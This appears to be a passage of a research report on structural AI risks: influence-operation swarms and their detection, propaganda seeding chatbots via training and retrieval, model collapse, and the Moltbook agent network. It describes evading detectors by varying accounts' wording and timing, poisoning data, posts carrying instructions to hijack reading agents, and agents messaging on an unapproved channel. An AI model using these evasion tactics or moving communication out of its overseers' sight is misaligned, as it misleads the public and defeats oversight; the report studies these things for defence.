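The Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* concludes that AI disinformation still isn't disrupting elections, and says voters are quite discerning. Its conclusion about elections is consistent with the other reports, but its view of voters is hard to reconcile with Hackenburg and colleagues' finding that people rarely noticed when a persuader's claims were false. Voters may have been safe mainly because few saw the material.

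Observers may also have missed some operations. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Trump admin's retreat from foreign-influence fight is weakening US defenses, sources say* that states and companies were getting less federal help against foreign influence before the vote. Campaigns on private messaging apps are particularly hard to see. But the 2024 election had a similar result. Matishak (2026) reports in *No evidence of successful foreign meddling in 2024 election, spy agencies found* that several countries ran influence campaigns that year, with no evidence that any succeeded, according to sources familiar with a classified US assessment.

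### Distrust of unknown voices and real evidence

Running a swarm is misuse of AI, and stopping its operator ends that campaign, so the campaign itself is not a structural risk under the one-change test. People's response to many such campaigns could be a structural risk, because they may stay cautious after any single operator is stopped.

Suppose 10% of the unfamiliar accounts in a discussion are fake and readers can't tell which. Readers who ignore every unfamiliar account avoid the fakes, but they also ignore the 90% that are real. A newcomer gains little by being honest, since readers can't tell that they are. Removing one swarm of fake accounts doesn't help much, because readers can't tell whether another has replaced it.

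Schroeder and colleagues expect readers and ranking algorithms to fall back on follower counts, verification badges and existing fame. Public debate would then become more like broadcasting, with a few prominent people addressing everyone else. Kevin Leyton-Brown, a co-author, says in UBC's *AI swarms could hijack democracy* that it could become harder for grassroots messages to get noticed. Schroeder and colleagues add that people might also return to professional journalism, which could be good if the outlets are accountable and open to different views.

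Open Measures' *After the Vote* reports that thousands of accounts promoted suspicions of fraud on the day of the midterms, but that these rumours faded sharply once President Trump said he was willing to accept the results. This shows the influence of one famous person over communities that already followed him, but it isn't evidence that AI has increased that influence.

Distrust could also protect people from evidence against them. A councillor filmed taking an envelope of cash could claim that the video was fabricated. Few people would have believed this when a convincing fake needed actors and a studio. Now that almost anyone can make one, the denial is more plausible even if the video is real. Writers on deepfakes often call this the liar's dividend. Saifuddin Ahmed, a communication researcher in Singapore, told CNA that his research in several countries points to this problem. He considers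 the slow loss of trust in institutions a bigger threat than changed votes.

Saifuddin adds that election results can't measure this loss. If he is right, an uneventful election is not evidence for or against his view. Researchers could get better evidence by asking people repeatedly over several years whether they believe footage known to be genuine.

Exposing an operation can add to the problem. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that some operators may welcome discovery because it leaves people unsure who else is fake. People can also accuse real users of being bots to discredit them. Researchers therefore have to warn people about swarms without implying that most strangers online are machines, a claim the evidence so far does not support.

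### Detecting swarms and measuring their effects

Schroeder and colleagues' first proposal is that platforms monitor live activity for unusual patterns of coordination, with public audits. This monitoring looks at how accounts behave, so nobody has to decide whether each political claim is true. The fox8 case supports this approach, since the accounts' coordination, rather than their writing, exposed them.

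False accusations are a serious problem. Suppose a platform has 100 million accounts, of which 100,000 belong to swarms. A detector that catches 90% of the swarm accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would flag 90,000 swarm accounts and 999,000 others, so more than nine in ten flagged accounts would be innocent. Looking for groups of linked accounts should reduce these errors, but real movements also consist of linked people who often become active at the same time.

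An operator could make the distinction harder by varying the accounts' wording, timing and apparent background. The accounts would then have only a shared opinion in common, as they would in a genuine campaign. Detection might still be useful if it forces operators to spend more effort on variety, and Schroeder and colleagues say that raising attackers' costs is a more realistic goal than stopping every attack. Detection would help less against operations like Storm-1516 that rely on established accounts, and stronger proof that an account belongs to a person would not stop that person from sharing a fake video.

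They also propose an "AI Influence Observatory", a network of universities, charities and international bodies that would standardise evidence and publish verified incident reports. Much of the public evidence comes from threat reports by technology firms and independent monitors, which offer only "a glimpse" of changing tactics, according to Tisler (2026) in *AI Is Changing Foreign Election Influence*. These organisations may also use different definitions. Cyabra's one-in-nine figure, for instance, includes profiles that people ran by hand. Shared definitions would let researchers tell whether AI-run accounts are becoming more common or monitors are just counting more kinds of fake account.

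Both proposals need data that platforms hold. Schroeder and colleagues want governments to encourage platforms to give independent researchers access that protects users' privacy. They doubt that companies will do enough voluntarily, because fake accounts can inflate the engagement figures that bring in revenue. They suggest barring noncompliant companies from advertising markets or app stores. They acknowledge that governments could use such powers to punish platforms they dislike, and that politicians who spread misleading material themselves may not want stronger rules.

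Access to data seems the most useful of these proposals, because it would help even if swarms have little effect on votes. To estimate an operation's effect, researchers need to know who saw its posts, how often, and how those people's opinions changed compared with similar people who saw none. Saifuddin told CNA that researchers' dependence on companies for such data is a problem, and that it is too early to say whether the safeguards worked in 2026. Without that data, an election that seems unaffected could be one where few people saw the operations or one where observers missed those that worked.

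## AI systems that learn from and cite machine-written text

A web page can mislead people who never visit it, because AI systems search the web for answers and developers train new models on text collected from it. AI now writes some of that text. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that AI writes all or part of about 9% of US news articles.

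### How an error circulates

Suppose an AI-written travel article says a bridge opened in 1931, when it actually opened in 1913. A chatbot finds the article and gives the wrong year to a blogger, who publishes it. A developer later collects both pages to train a new model, which learns the same mistake. Anyone who checks the date now finds two websites and a chatbot that agree, although all three got it from the same error.

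The article affects the chatbot through retrieval, in which the chatbot searches for pages and reads them before answering a question. Retrieval can spread an error within hours, but correcting the page also stops the error quickly. Training is slower, because a developer has to collect and filter the text, then train and release the model. Once a model has learned the wrong year, correcting the article does not correct the model, which may repeat the year without citing a source that a reader could check.

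Correcting the article in time would have stopped this error, so the error alone doesn't count as a structural risk under the one-change test. The loop as a whole probably does, because no single writer, website or developer controls how much unchecked text enters it.

### Facts lost through repeated rewriting

Hammond and colleagues tested what happens to facts when models repeatedly rewrite a text. They had GPT-4 write ten factual questions about each of 100 BuzzFeed news articles. GPT-3.5 then repeatedly rewrote each article in different styles, such as a humorous one or one for teenagers. After each rewrite, GPT-3.5 answered the ten questions from the new version and GPT-4 marked the answers. The share of correct answers fell from about 96% at first to below 60% by the eighth rewrite.

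A steady loss of about 6% of the remaining correct answers per rewrite would produce this result. An editor who compared each version only with the one before it might not notice such a small loss. But a wrong answer does not always mean the article had become false, because a version for teenagers may just leave out a detail. A current model would probably also preserve more of the information.

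The models in this experiment could not go back to the original article. A chatbot that retrieves the original avoids the errors of the later versions, but may still add its own. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) cites a study in which about one in nine factual claims in Google's AI summaries had no support in the cited sources. Most of these claims lacked a citation, and a small fraction were fabricated.

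### Model collapse

Training can lose information in a similar way through model collapse, the loss of variety and accuracy in models trained repeatedly on the output of earlier models. This happens partly because any sample leaves out some rare cases, and the next model cannot learn cases missing from its training data.

Suppose some real data follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. The first model estimates the curve's mean and variance from 100 real values and generates 100 new ones. The second model sees only those new values, estimates the curve from them and generates 100 more, and so on. Each model uses maximum likelihood, which means that it picks the curve under which its sample would have been most probable. For a normal distribution, the estimated variance is then the average squared distance of the values from their own mean. This is slightly too small on average,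 because a sample's own mean is closer to its values than the true mean is. With $n$ values per generation, the expected variance changes by

$$E[\hat\sigma^2_{t+1}] = \left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)E[\hat\sigma^2_t].$$

With 100 values, it falls by 1% each time. After 100 generations it is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%, of the original.

Rare values decline the most. If the variance fell to exactly 37% of its original level and the mean stayed the same, the share of values more than two original standard deviations above the mean would fall from 1 in 44 to about 1 in 2,100. The mean also drifts, typically by about 0.8 of an original standard deviation over the 100 generations, because each model copies the previous model's error and adds a new one.

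Dividing by $n-1$ instead of $n$ when estimating the variance removes the average loss of 1%, but the variance still gradually shrinks because random errors multiply from one generation to the next. A 10% fall followed by a 10% rise, for example, leaves it at 99% of where it started. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) treats the process as a random walk and finds that biased estimates, such as those from maximum likelihood, speed it up.

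### Keeping the original data

In the bell-curve example, each model learns only from the previous model's output. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens if developers instead keep the original data and add each generation's output to it. The second model would then learn from 200 values, the third from 300, and so on. The expected loss of variance is 1% in the first generation, a quarter of that in the second and a ninth in the third. These losses shrink so quickly that the expected variance never falls below about 98% of the original, however many generations follow.

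Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved a similar limit on the error of simple linear models. They also trained small language models on TinyStories, a collection of stories at a kindergarten reading level. The models got steadily worse when each generation's stories replaced the previous ones, but stayed as good or improved when the new stories were added to the old ones. Keeping the original stories was enough to prevent the decline in this experiment, even though GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written them. The results for images were less reassuring, because models that generated faces still varied major features such as gender but seemed to stop producing details such as glasses.

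Whether keeping the data prevents collapse also depends on how collapse is defined. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, found eight definitions in 28 papers. Some researchers count any increase in error compared with training on real data alone, and others count only errors that grow without limit. This explains some apparently contradictory results. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) reports that accumulating too much synthetic data produces a worse final model than training on real data alone, which is collapse by the first definition but not the second. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites a result in which collapse persists when developers mix real and synthetic data. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) calls collapse inevitable for models trained only on synthetic data, and cites a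 proof that a high enough share of real data is critical for stability.

Schaeffer and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the earlier paper, argue that the worst predictions assume unrealistic training. Developers have been adding data rather than deleting it. Meta trained its first Llama model on 1.4 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), its second on 2 trillion and its third on 15 trillion. Schaeffer and colleagues consider the loss of rare information a more serious threat, and note that it could particularly harm marginalised groups. The growth in datasets doesn't show how much of the new text people wrote, though, and developers rarely publish that share, so it is hard to tell how close current training is to the safe case.

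In practice, models learn from several other models as well as from their own predecessors. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) finds that in a network of models that learn from each other, a model collapses if unstable data reach it, directly or through other models. A model trained only on synthetic data can stay stable if the model that supplied the data had stable sources. *Multi-modal Synthetic Data Training and Model Collapse* (2025) finds that adding models to the loop can make collapse worse, unless the added models stay fixed and first learned from human-made data. A developer that filters its data carefully may therefore still depend on how other developers trained the models whose output it uses.

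### The Pravda network

Some people may publish text specifically to influence AI systems, a tactic that researchers call LLM grooming. The best-known suspected case is the Pravda network, a group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in dozens of languages. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that the network has 150 sites and takes its content from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) reports that the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024. Both articles draw on a March 2025 report by NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites.

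NewsGuard asked ten chatbots about false claims spread by the Pravda network and reported that about a third of their answers repeated the claims. According to Ridl, 56 of the 450 answers linked directly to Pravda sites.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found that chatbots supported false claims much less often than NewsGuard had reported. In April 2025 they asked four chatbots 13 questions, each four times from Britain and four times from Switzerland. Only 5% of the 416 answers supported a false claim, and 8% cited a Pravda site. Most answers that cited one warned that the claim was unverified or linked it to disinformation, but about a third of those that did not support the claim presented the site as one source among "conflicting reports". Alyukov and colleagues criticise NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions, for using obscure questions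 designed to get around safety filters, and for counting some answers that had flagged the claims as disinformation.

These and two other audits measured different things, so their figures are not directly comparable:

| Audit | What it counted | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | Repeated a false claim | about 33% |
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | Linked to a Pravda site | 12% |
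| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | Supported a false claim | 5% |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | Cited a Pravda site | 8% |
| ISD, 300 questions in five languages | Included any Russian state-attributed content | 18% |
| NPR and NewsGuard, July 2026 | Did not fully debunk a false claim | about 25% |

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD) counted content from Russian state media and other Russian operations as well as from Pravda. This content appeared in almost a quarter of answers to questions designed to draw out pro-Russian views, but in just over a tenth of answers to neutral questions.

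Alyukov and colleagues attribute chatbots' citations of the Pravda network to data voids, which are topics that reliable sources barely cover. In their audit, the citations appeared almost entirely in answers to questions about obscure details that closely matched the network's own stories. If nobody else has written about a supposed laboratory in a particular town, a chatbot that searches for it may find only Pravda. Alyukov and colleagues conclude that uneven information online is probably a bigger problem than foreign manipulation. The two explanations are compatible, because an operator can look for topics that nobody covers and write about them. The paper acknowledges that people may create some voids deliberately.

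In a 2026 test, NPR and NewsGuard put 30 questions about 15 recent false stories from Russia, China and Iran to six chatbots and four search engines. The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time and left them unchallenged less often than search results did. The AI summaries above search results left the stories unchallenged more often than the ordinary links did, although Google's summaries did better than Microsoft's. Google objected that the questions were unrepresentative and that many of the failed answers still contained useful context. The test suggests that replacing search with a chatbot can make people less likely to see a false story go unchallenged, at least for English questions about stories that fact-checkers have already investigated.

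None of these audits shows that the Pravda network changed what models learned in training, since a chatbot that cites a page has usually retrieved it while answering. If the network's 3.6 million articles averaged 500 tokens and all survived filtering, they would make up only about 0.01% of the 15 trillion tokens used to train Llama 3. They could still matter on topics where little else exists.

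Developers can remove known propaganda sites from training data. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which describes an open model for European languages, reports filtering out the Pravda network and other sites sanctioned by the EU. The model's developers believed they were the first to filter out state propaganda this way, though Meta also told NPR that it filters its training data. A list of banned sites would miss new propaganda sites and any site that copies claims from the banned ones.

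### State media in training data

There is better evidence that ordinary state media influence models through training, whether or not a government intended this. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that 1.64% of the Chinese-language documents in CulturaX, an open collection of training text, matched media that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share reached 24%.

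They then trained an existing open model, Llama 2, on more of this material. After as few as 6,400 documents, it gave a more pro-government answer than the original model nearly 80% of the time when asked in Chinese. The effect carried over to other languages. The experiment shows that such text can change a model's answers, but it probably exaggerates the effect in ordinary training, where other text would dilute this material.

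Waight and colleagues also found that commercial models had memorised some state-coordinated text. When given the first half of a distinctive phrase from it, the models completed the phrase as expected 3–10% of the time, at least as often as they did for general web text. When the researchers asked commercial models the same questions in Chinese and English, human judges rated the Chinese answer as more favourable to China's government in 75% of comparisons. Across 37 countries, models also tended to give more pro-government answers in the languages of countries with less media freedom. This is a correlation, and censorship could contribute to it by removing critical text as well as by adding favourable text. Euronews (2026) reports a smaller study by the research group Policy Genome, which also found that the language of a question affects how likely a chatbot is to repeat propaganda about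 the war in Ukraine.

Smaller languages are probably more exposed. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, searched FineWeb, a large open collection of web text for training models. State media of all kinds, including independent public broadcasters, supplied 17.8% of the Uyghur pages and 7.8% of the Belarusian ones, but only 0.2% of the Chinese ones, because so much other Chinese text exists. Li and colleagues also let models retrieve articles about territorial disputes, and found that articles from a country's state media moved the models' answers towards that country's claims. The effect was strongest for English-language outlets aimed at foreigners.

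### Fewer visits to the sites that supply facts

Reliable pages can fill a data void, but someone has to write them. News sites fund this work through advertising and subscriptions, while Wikipedia relies on donors and volunteers. An AI system can use their work to answer a question without sending the reader to their sites.

The Pew Research Center (2025), in *Google users are less likely to click on links when an AI summary appears in the results*, studied the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. They clicked an ordinary search result in 8% of visits to results pages with an AI summary, compared with 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked a link inside the summary in 1% of visits to pages with one. The summaries may not have caused the whole difference, because Google may show them more often for simple questions that need no further reading. Google disputed Pew's method and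 said in August 2025 that total clicks from its search engine to websites were about the same as a year earlier. It did not publish the data behind this claim, so outsiders could not check whether some kinds of site had lost visitors while others gained them.

In October 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported that the site's human page views had fallen by about 8% compared with the same months of 2024. It blamed AI answers in search and younger people looking for information on social video platforms. The estimate depends on separating people from bots. An apparent rise in visits earlier that year had turned out to come largely from bots built to look human.

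Chatbots seem to reduce contributions to some sites but not others. *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) examined Stack Overflow, where programmers answer one another's questions. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity there had fallen by 25% relative to similar Russian and Chinese sites, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and to mathematics forums, where it was less useful. ChatGPT is therefore a likely cause, although Stack Overflow may have had problems that the other sites didn't. *Exploring the Impact of ChatGPT on Wikipedia Engagement* (Reeves, Yin and Simperl, 2024) found no fall in editing after ChatGPT's release. The difference may be that chatbots can answer a programmer's question but can't replace the satisfaction of improving an encyclopedia.

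A programmer who gets a correct answer from ChatGPT loses nothing and probably saves time, but the answer stays in a private conversation, where other programmers can't find it and future models can't learn from it. If few people publicly discuss a new programming tool, chatbots will have little information about it beyond the maker's own documentation.

Publishers can respond by blocking the programs that collect web pages, but this changes the mix of sources that remain. Li and colleagues found that outlets under state editorial control supplied 39% of English state-media pages in 2013 and 93% in 2025. The share rose sharply after mid-2024, mainly because independent public broadcasters supplied fewer pages, which Li and colleagues attribute to publishers opting out. With outlet classifications from 2022 instead of 2025, the share rises from 33% to 82% over the same period. State media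 as a whole made up only 0.19% of English pages in 2025, and commercial developers may pay publishers for text that open collections lack.

Blocking AI crawlers is a collective-action problem because each broadcaster gains by doing it, but all are worse off when many do. A broadcaster that blocks crawlers keeps control of its work, while one that unblocks them gives its work away and barely changes the mix of text available to AI systems. If many block crawlers, a larger share of the text left on the open web comes from people who want AI systems to copy it. Alyukov and colleagues recommend more support for journalism and academic research for a related reason, which is that both can fill the information gaps that unreliable sites exploit.

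### AI systems as sources of knowledge

Marchal and colleagues at Google DeepMind and Google Research consider what could happen if AI systems take a larger part in producing knowledge. They call a system an epistemic agent if it can pursue goals about knowledge without sustained human input and its actions shape the information that others rely on. Such a system might run experiments, report news or decide what an archive keeps. They describe three risks to society: distortion, dependence and sameness.

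In one example of distortion, an AI agent that reports on financial markets reads a fictional story about a company's collapse on social media and reports it as news. Other AI systems then spread the report. If some of these systems also trade, their sales could push down the company's share price and make the story look true. Checking several sources would not help much, because they all lead back to the same story. A false consensus can form this way even if nobody intends it, unlike one created by the operator of an AI swarm.

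People could come to depend more on AI because it produces more information than they can check. They would then need AI to tell them what to believe, even if they couldn't see how it weighed conflicting sources. Marchal and colleagues call the result "collective cognitive atrophy", and suggest that in some fields people might depend completely on AI experts whose work they no longer understand. Chatbot users today can still open the cited pages, but this protects them only if they do and the pages contain independent evidence.

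If many people rely on AI agents with overlapping training data and similar goals, those agents might favour the same questions, methods and kinds of evidence, and overlook knowledge outside the mainstream. Hammond and colleagues argue that if a few models underlie most AI agents, the agents will tend to share weaknesses. Asking a second chatbot would then be a weaker check on the first one's answer than it seems.

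Marchal and colleagues also expect benefits. AI could check facts quickly, warn people about misleading arguments, help patients question a doctor's advice and record oral traditions that archives have missed. Some of this already happens. Mike Caulfield, an expert on digital literacy, told NPR that a chatbot had found the evidence against a conspiracy theory that had been debunked only in Turkish, and had explained it to him in English.

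Their analysis is mostly a forecast. Distortion has the most direct support, from the rewriting experiment and from the effects of state media on models. The evidence for complete dependence is much weaker, because such dependence would require people across a whole field to lose the ability to check AI's work, and studies of individual chatbot users cannot show whether that is happening.

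## Moltbook, a social network of AI agents

On Moltbook, AI agents write to each other directly, whereas in most of the cases so far AI systems affect one another through prices or through web pages that other systems read. The site opened on 28 January 2026 as a forum where agents post, comment and vote while people only watch. Within days, agents had posted about their own consciousness, founded a religion called Crustafarianism and called for the end of humanity. Researchers have since found little real conversation on the site. They also can't reliably tell which posts people prompted, so it is unclear whether these posts show that groups of agents can develop shared beliefs by themselves.

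### How agents joined and who controlled them

Matt Schlicht, head of Octane AI, created Moltbook, and Meta bought it in March 2026. Most of its agents ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that lets a language model carry out tasks on its owner's computer. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) describes how agents joined and took part. The owner installed a file with instructions for the agent to fetch a checklist from Moltbook's server every few hours (every half hour from 5 February) and work through it. The agent read the feed, sometimes commented or posted, and then stopped until the next visit. The owner confirmed the account by email and with a post on X. Owners could choose an agent's personality and topics, or tell it exactly what to post.

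Moltbook reported 2.92 million registered agents on 1 October 2026, but only 214,000 had a confirmed link to a person, according to Exame's *Quem decide o que a IA publica?* (2026). Registrations are a poor measure of the site's size. According to Afisha Daily's *Появилась соцсеть для ИИ-агентов*, the security researcher Gal Nagli said he had registered 500,000 accounts with a single agent. De Marzo, Marin and colleagues counted about 185,000 active agents in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026), which had written over 4 million posts and 19 million comments.

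It is even less clear how many people ran the agents. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) cites the security company Wiz, which found from an exposed database that about 17,000 people operated the 1.5 million agents then registered, an average of 88 each. Zerhoudi and colleagues instead found 106,916 X accounts linked to agents, all but eight of which controlled exactly one agent, and concluded that there were no bot farms. But one person can open many X accounts, and 71% of these had no profile picture or description, so a small number of people could still have run many agents.

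### Many comments, few conversations

Zerhoudi and colleagues analysed 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments from the site's first 40 days. About 60% of posts received no comments. When a post did receive one, the first typically arrived within 55 seconds. But 91% of posters never commented in their own threads, and in 86% of threads no comment received a reply. Only 3.3% of the links between agents were mutual, meaning each had responded to the other. Zerhoudi and colleagues compare this with 22% for following on Twitter and 30–60% for interaction in other online communities. Li found 1.1% in a smaller sample. Both studies may underestimate how much the agents conversed, because their data missed many comments, including some deep in long threads.

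Most comments also did not engage with the post's argument. A language model trained on human debates classified about 65% of comments as having no argumentative connection to the text they answered, and 0.01% as disagreeing with it.

De Marzo and colleagues emphasise Moltbook's similarities with human forums. In both, a few accounts produce much of the content, a few posts get most of the attention, and interest in a post fades with time. But these patterns are weak evidence of social behaviour, because a handful of high-volume scripts could produce some of them.

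Zerhoudi and colleagues explain the lack of conversation mainly by the checklist, which for the first month did not tell agents to look for replies to their own posts. They used archived copies of Moltbook's instruction files to compare activity before and after each change:

| Change in 2026 | What followed |
|---|---|
| 8 February: limits on what new agents can do in their first 24 hours | First-day actions per new agent fell by 88% |
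| 14 February: ban on cryptocurrency promotion in the main community | Daily crypto posts there fell by 83% |
| 25 February: a puzzle to solve before a post appears, and looser rules on following other agents | Daily posts rose by 160%, and the spam rate rose from 8.3% to 15.6% |
| About 1 March: a new checklist, which says not to post just because time has passed | Daily posts fell by 48% |

There was no comparison group, so other events could explain part of these changes. The 83% figure probably overstates the effect of the crypto ban, because total posting also fell and crypto's share of the main community only went from 40.5% to 35.7%. The new checklist also made replying to activity on their own posts the first priority for agents, but they were no more likely to return to their threads in the four days of data that followed.

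Still, the results suggest that Moltbook's operator could change the behaviour of many agents by editing one file. Problems that come from the file therefore don't count as structural risks under the one-change test. They would be harder to fix on a network where agents followed instructions from thousands of different sources. The shared file is also dangerous, because anyone who took control of it could send instructions to all the agents that fetch it.

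### Whether agents influenced one another

Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, examined whether agents changed through contact with others. They converted each post into a list of numbers representing its meaning, so that posts about similar things had similar numbers. The daily average of these numbers soon stabilized, but individual posts remained varied, so the agents were not converging on a few topics. Agents barely adapted to feedback or to the agents they interacted with, and no account kept its influence for long. Li, Li and Zhou call this "interaction without influence".

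In *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied the activity of 148,000 agents over a month and reached a very different conclusion. They report that agents responded strongly to social rewards, converged on the norms of particular communities and enforced those norms on others.

The two studies may be measuring different things, since agents could adopt a community's usual format without changing what they write about. Shared norms about topics seem unlikely, because Zerhoudi and colleagues found that only 12 of the 863 communities with enough posts to analyse had a clear focus, and that the travel community contained nothing about travel.

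Similar behaviour is also weak evidence that agents influence each other, because two agents that run the same language model and follow the same checklist may write alike without reading each other's posts. An experiment could separate these explanations by giving randomly chosen posts an extra upvote and watching how other agents respond. Zerhoudi and colleagues cite a 2013 experiment of this kind on a human platform, where a single upvote made further upvotes 32% more likely.

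### Concentration and spam

A few accounts posted very often. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) reports that one made 6,384 posts in 15 days, or about one every three and a half minutes. Attention was also concentrated. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) cites a finding that the top 10% of posts received almost 97% of upvotes.

Li identified four accounts that wrote 131,399 comments, nearly all of them on 5 February. When two or more of the four commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart, which suggests that a script controlled them. An operator could use such accounts as a crude version of an AI swarm. Li describes their output as 32% of all comments, but that figure covers only the comments collected up to that point. The four accounts' known comments make up about 3% of the 3.86 million that Li reports agents had posted by 10 February.

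How much of Moltbook was spam depends heavily on the definition. In Zerhoudi and colleagues' sample, 10% of posts were flagged as spam in Moltbook's data. But they also found that 64% of posts in the main community, which held 63% of all posts, were automated commands to create cryptocurrency tokens. These commands alone made up about 41% of the site's posts.

Some of the content was more dangerous. Zerhoudi and colleagues' classifier labelled 28% of a filtered set of posts and comments as toxic, manipulative or malicious, and ten accounts produced a fifth of this material. Its manipulation category includes fear appeals and anti-human rhetoric, so the 28% shouldn't be read as the share that could cause harm. Li cites another study in which 2.6% of content contained instructions meant to hijack any agent that read them.

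Posting on the site has since become concentrated in fewer accounts, and the topics have become less strange. In Exame's sample of 24,538 posts, the ten busiest accounts wrote 52% of posts between June and September 2026, up from 6% when the site first became famous. Posts about consciousness and existence fell from 5.4% to 1.1%, and posts about the engineering of agents rose from 15.7% to 27.6%.

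### Who was behind the striking posts

A post on Moltbook can come from an agent following its checklist, an agent whose owner told it what to say, a script, or a person. Li cites an investigation by the news site 404 Media, which found that the exposed database let people post as any agent. Some of the most widely shared screenshots came from human marketing accounts or showed posts that did not exist on the site. Moltbook has since added a puzzle meant to be easy for AI and hard for people. But a person can give it to a chatbot, and an agent that solves it may still be following its owner's orders.

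The account eudaemon_0 shows why an automated account isn't necessarily independent of its owner. It wrote a widely reported post called "The humans are screenshotting us", according to Hindustan Times' *AI agents, Moltys, on Moltbook are reacting to humans*. *Autoreflection* (2026) finds that it made 6,224 comments in eleven days, almost half of them less than five seconds after the previous one, which is faster than a person can type. But the account mostly posted about how agents can trust each other, and its owner was using it to build a security tool for agents. That project may have shaped what the account wrote even if nobody requested any particular post.

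Li offers the most detailed estimate of human involvement, based on the timing of posts. An agent that follows a schedule should post at fairly even intervals, while one prompted by a person should post irregularly. Li divided the standard deviation of each account's intervals by their average, which gives 0 for perfectly regular posting. Li classifies accounts that score below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% were autonomous by this measure, 54.8% were human-influenced, and 29.9% fell in between.

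These percentages are much less certain than they look. Moltbook changed its schedule from every few hours to every half hour during the period Li studied. An agent that posted every four hours for five days and every half hour for the next five would have an average interval of 53 minutes and a standard deviation of 66. Its score would be about 1.24, so Li would count it as human-influenced even if it had followed the schedule exactly. Zerhoudi and colleagues found irregular timing in 99 of the 100 busiest agents that were still active, and took their rapid bursts of activity as a sign of scripts. The two studies draw nearly opposite conclusions from irregular timing, although Zerhoudi and colleagues counted comments as well as posts.

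Li tested the method mainly on a shutdown after the database leak, when the site reset every agent's access key. In the first six hours after the site reopened, 88% of the accounts that posted had irregular timing, which Li attributes to owners reconnecting their agents by hand. Elsewhere, Li says regular accounts increased over the following days because they needed no manual reconfiguration. These explanations can't both be right if every agent needed a new key. Li also says the shutdown lasted 44 hours, but the start and end times in the paper are almost 68 hours apart.

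Li then traced six famous themes to the first accounts that posted them. None of these accounts was clearly autonomous by Li's measure, but Li could classify only four of them. If 15.3% of accounts are autonomous, four accounts chosen at random would include no autonomous ones about half the time. Posts attacking humanity fell from 0.43% to 0.06% of all posts after the shutdown, which fits Li's view that people had been promoting them, but the joke may also have lost its novelty.

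Nobody therefore has a reliable estimate of how much of the content on Moltbook was written or prompted by people. Li had no posts whose origin was certain, and excluded 82% of accounts because they had posted too little. Better evidence would have to come from records of what owners told their agents. Agent identifiers could show who is responsible for a post, but not whether that person asked for it.

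### Conventions in controlled experiments

Experiments avoid the attribution problem because the researchers write all the instructions. Li, Li and Zhou cite an experiment by Ashery and colleagues (2025) on how conventions form. Pairs of language-model agents repeatedly chose a name from a list and earned a reward if they chose the same one. Agents remembered only their own recent rounds and could not see the whole group, yet each group settled on a single name.

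This can happen without a leader. Suppose six of an agent's last ten partners chose the name Q and four chose M. If the next partner is similar, the agent has a 60% chance of matching with Q and a 40% chance with M, so it chooses Q. Its partners then see Q more often, and a small accidental lead grows until nearly everyone uses Q. Ashery and colleagues also found that a group could favour one name even when its members showed no preference individually, and that a committed minority could replace an established convention.

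Agents on Moltbook had far less reason to agree than agents in the experiments. They were not rewarded for matching each other, most exchanges ended after one comment, and the same two agents rarely met again. It is also unclear how much they remembered. Zerhoudi and colleagues say agents kept no memory between visits, while Li, Li and Zhou list memory as a feature that sets Moltbook apart from earlier agent societies. The experiments show that agents can form conventions when agreement is rewarded, so the weak evidence for norms on Moltbook is not reassuring about agents that have to coordinate to do their jobs.

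### From shared ratings to a social score

Such coordination could affect people who never chose to take part, for example in a welfare system. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025), a report from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, describes a scenario in which agents' shared ratings become an unofficial social score.

Suppose a housing agency's agent marks an applicant as unreliable because she missed a message while in hospital. A benefits agency's agent receives the mark and asks her for extra documents. A job centre's agent sees the resulting delay and lowers her rating again. All three agencies now treat her as unreliable because of one missed message, although no official approved a score. If the housing agency corrects its record, the other two ratings remain. Fixing any one agent would barely help other applicants, so this case would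 pass the one-change test.

Some of the steps have happened separately. Agents on Moltbook described their owners to other agents, and 17% of posts before the shutdown used phrases like "my human". But Moltbook's own instructions suggested the subject, and some posts, such as one offering to sell the agent's human, read as jokes. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that agents in a 2026 test exchanged messages on a channel nobody had approved. Agents have also formed conventions in experiments, although the evidence from Moltbook is mixed.

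None of the Moltbook studies reports that agents rated people on a common scale or that an agent refused someone a service because of another agent's rating, which are the steps that would harm people. Moltbook's ratings applied to agents and their posts, and they carried little information even about those. For example, 97% of comments received no upvotes, and the agent with the highest reputation score had written only four posts. Evidence of the harmful steps would have to come from agencies and companies whose agents already make decisions about people.

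## What the cases share, and why the risks are hard to guard against

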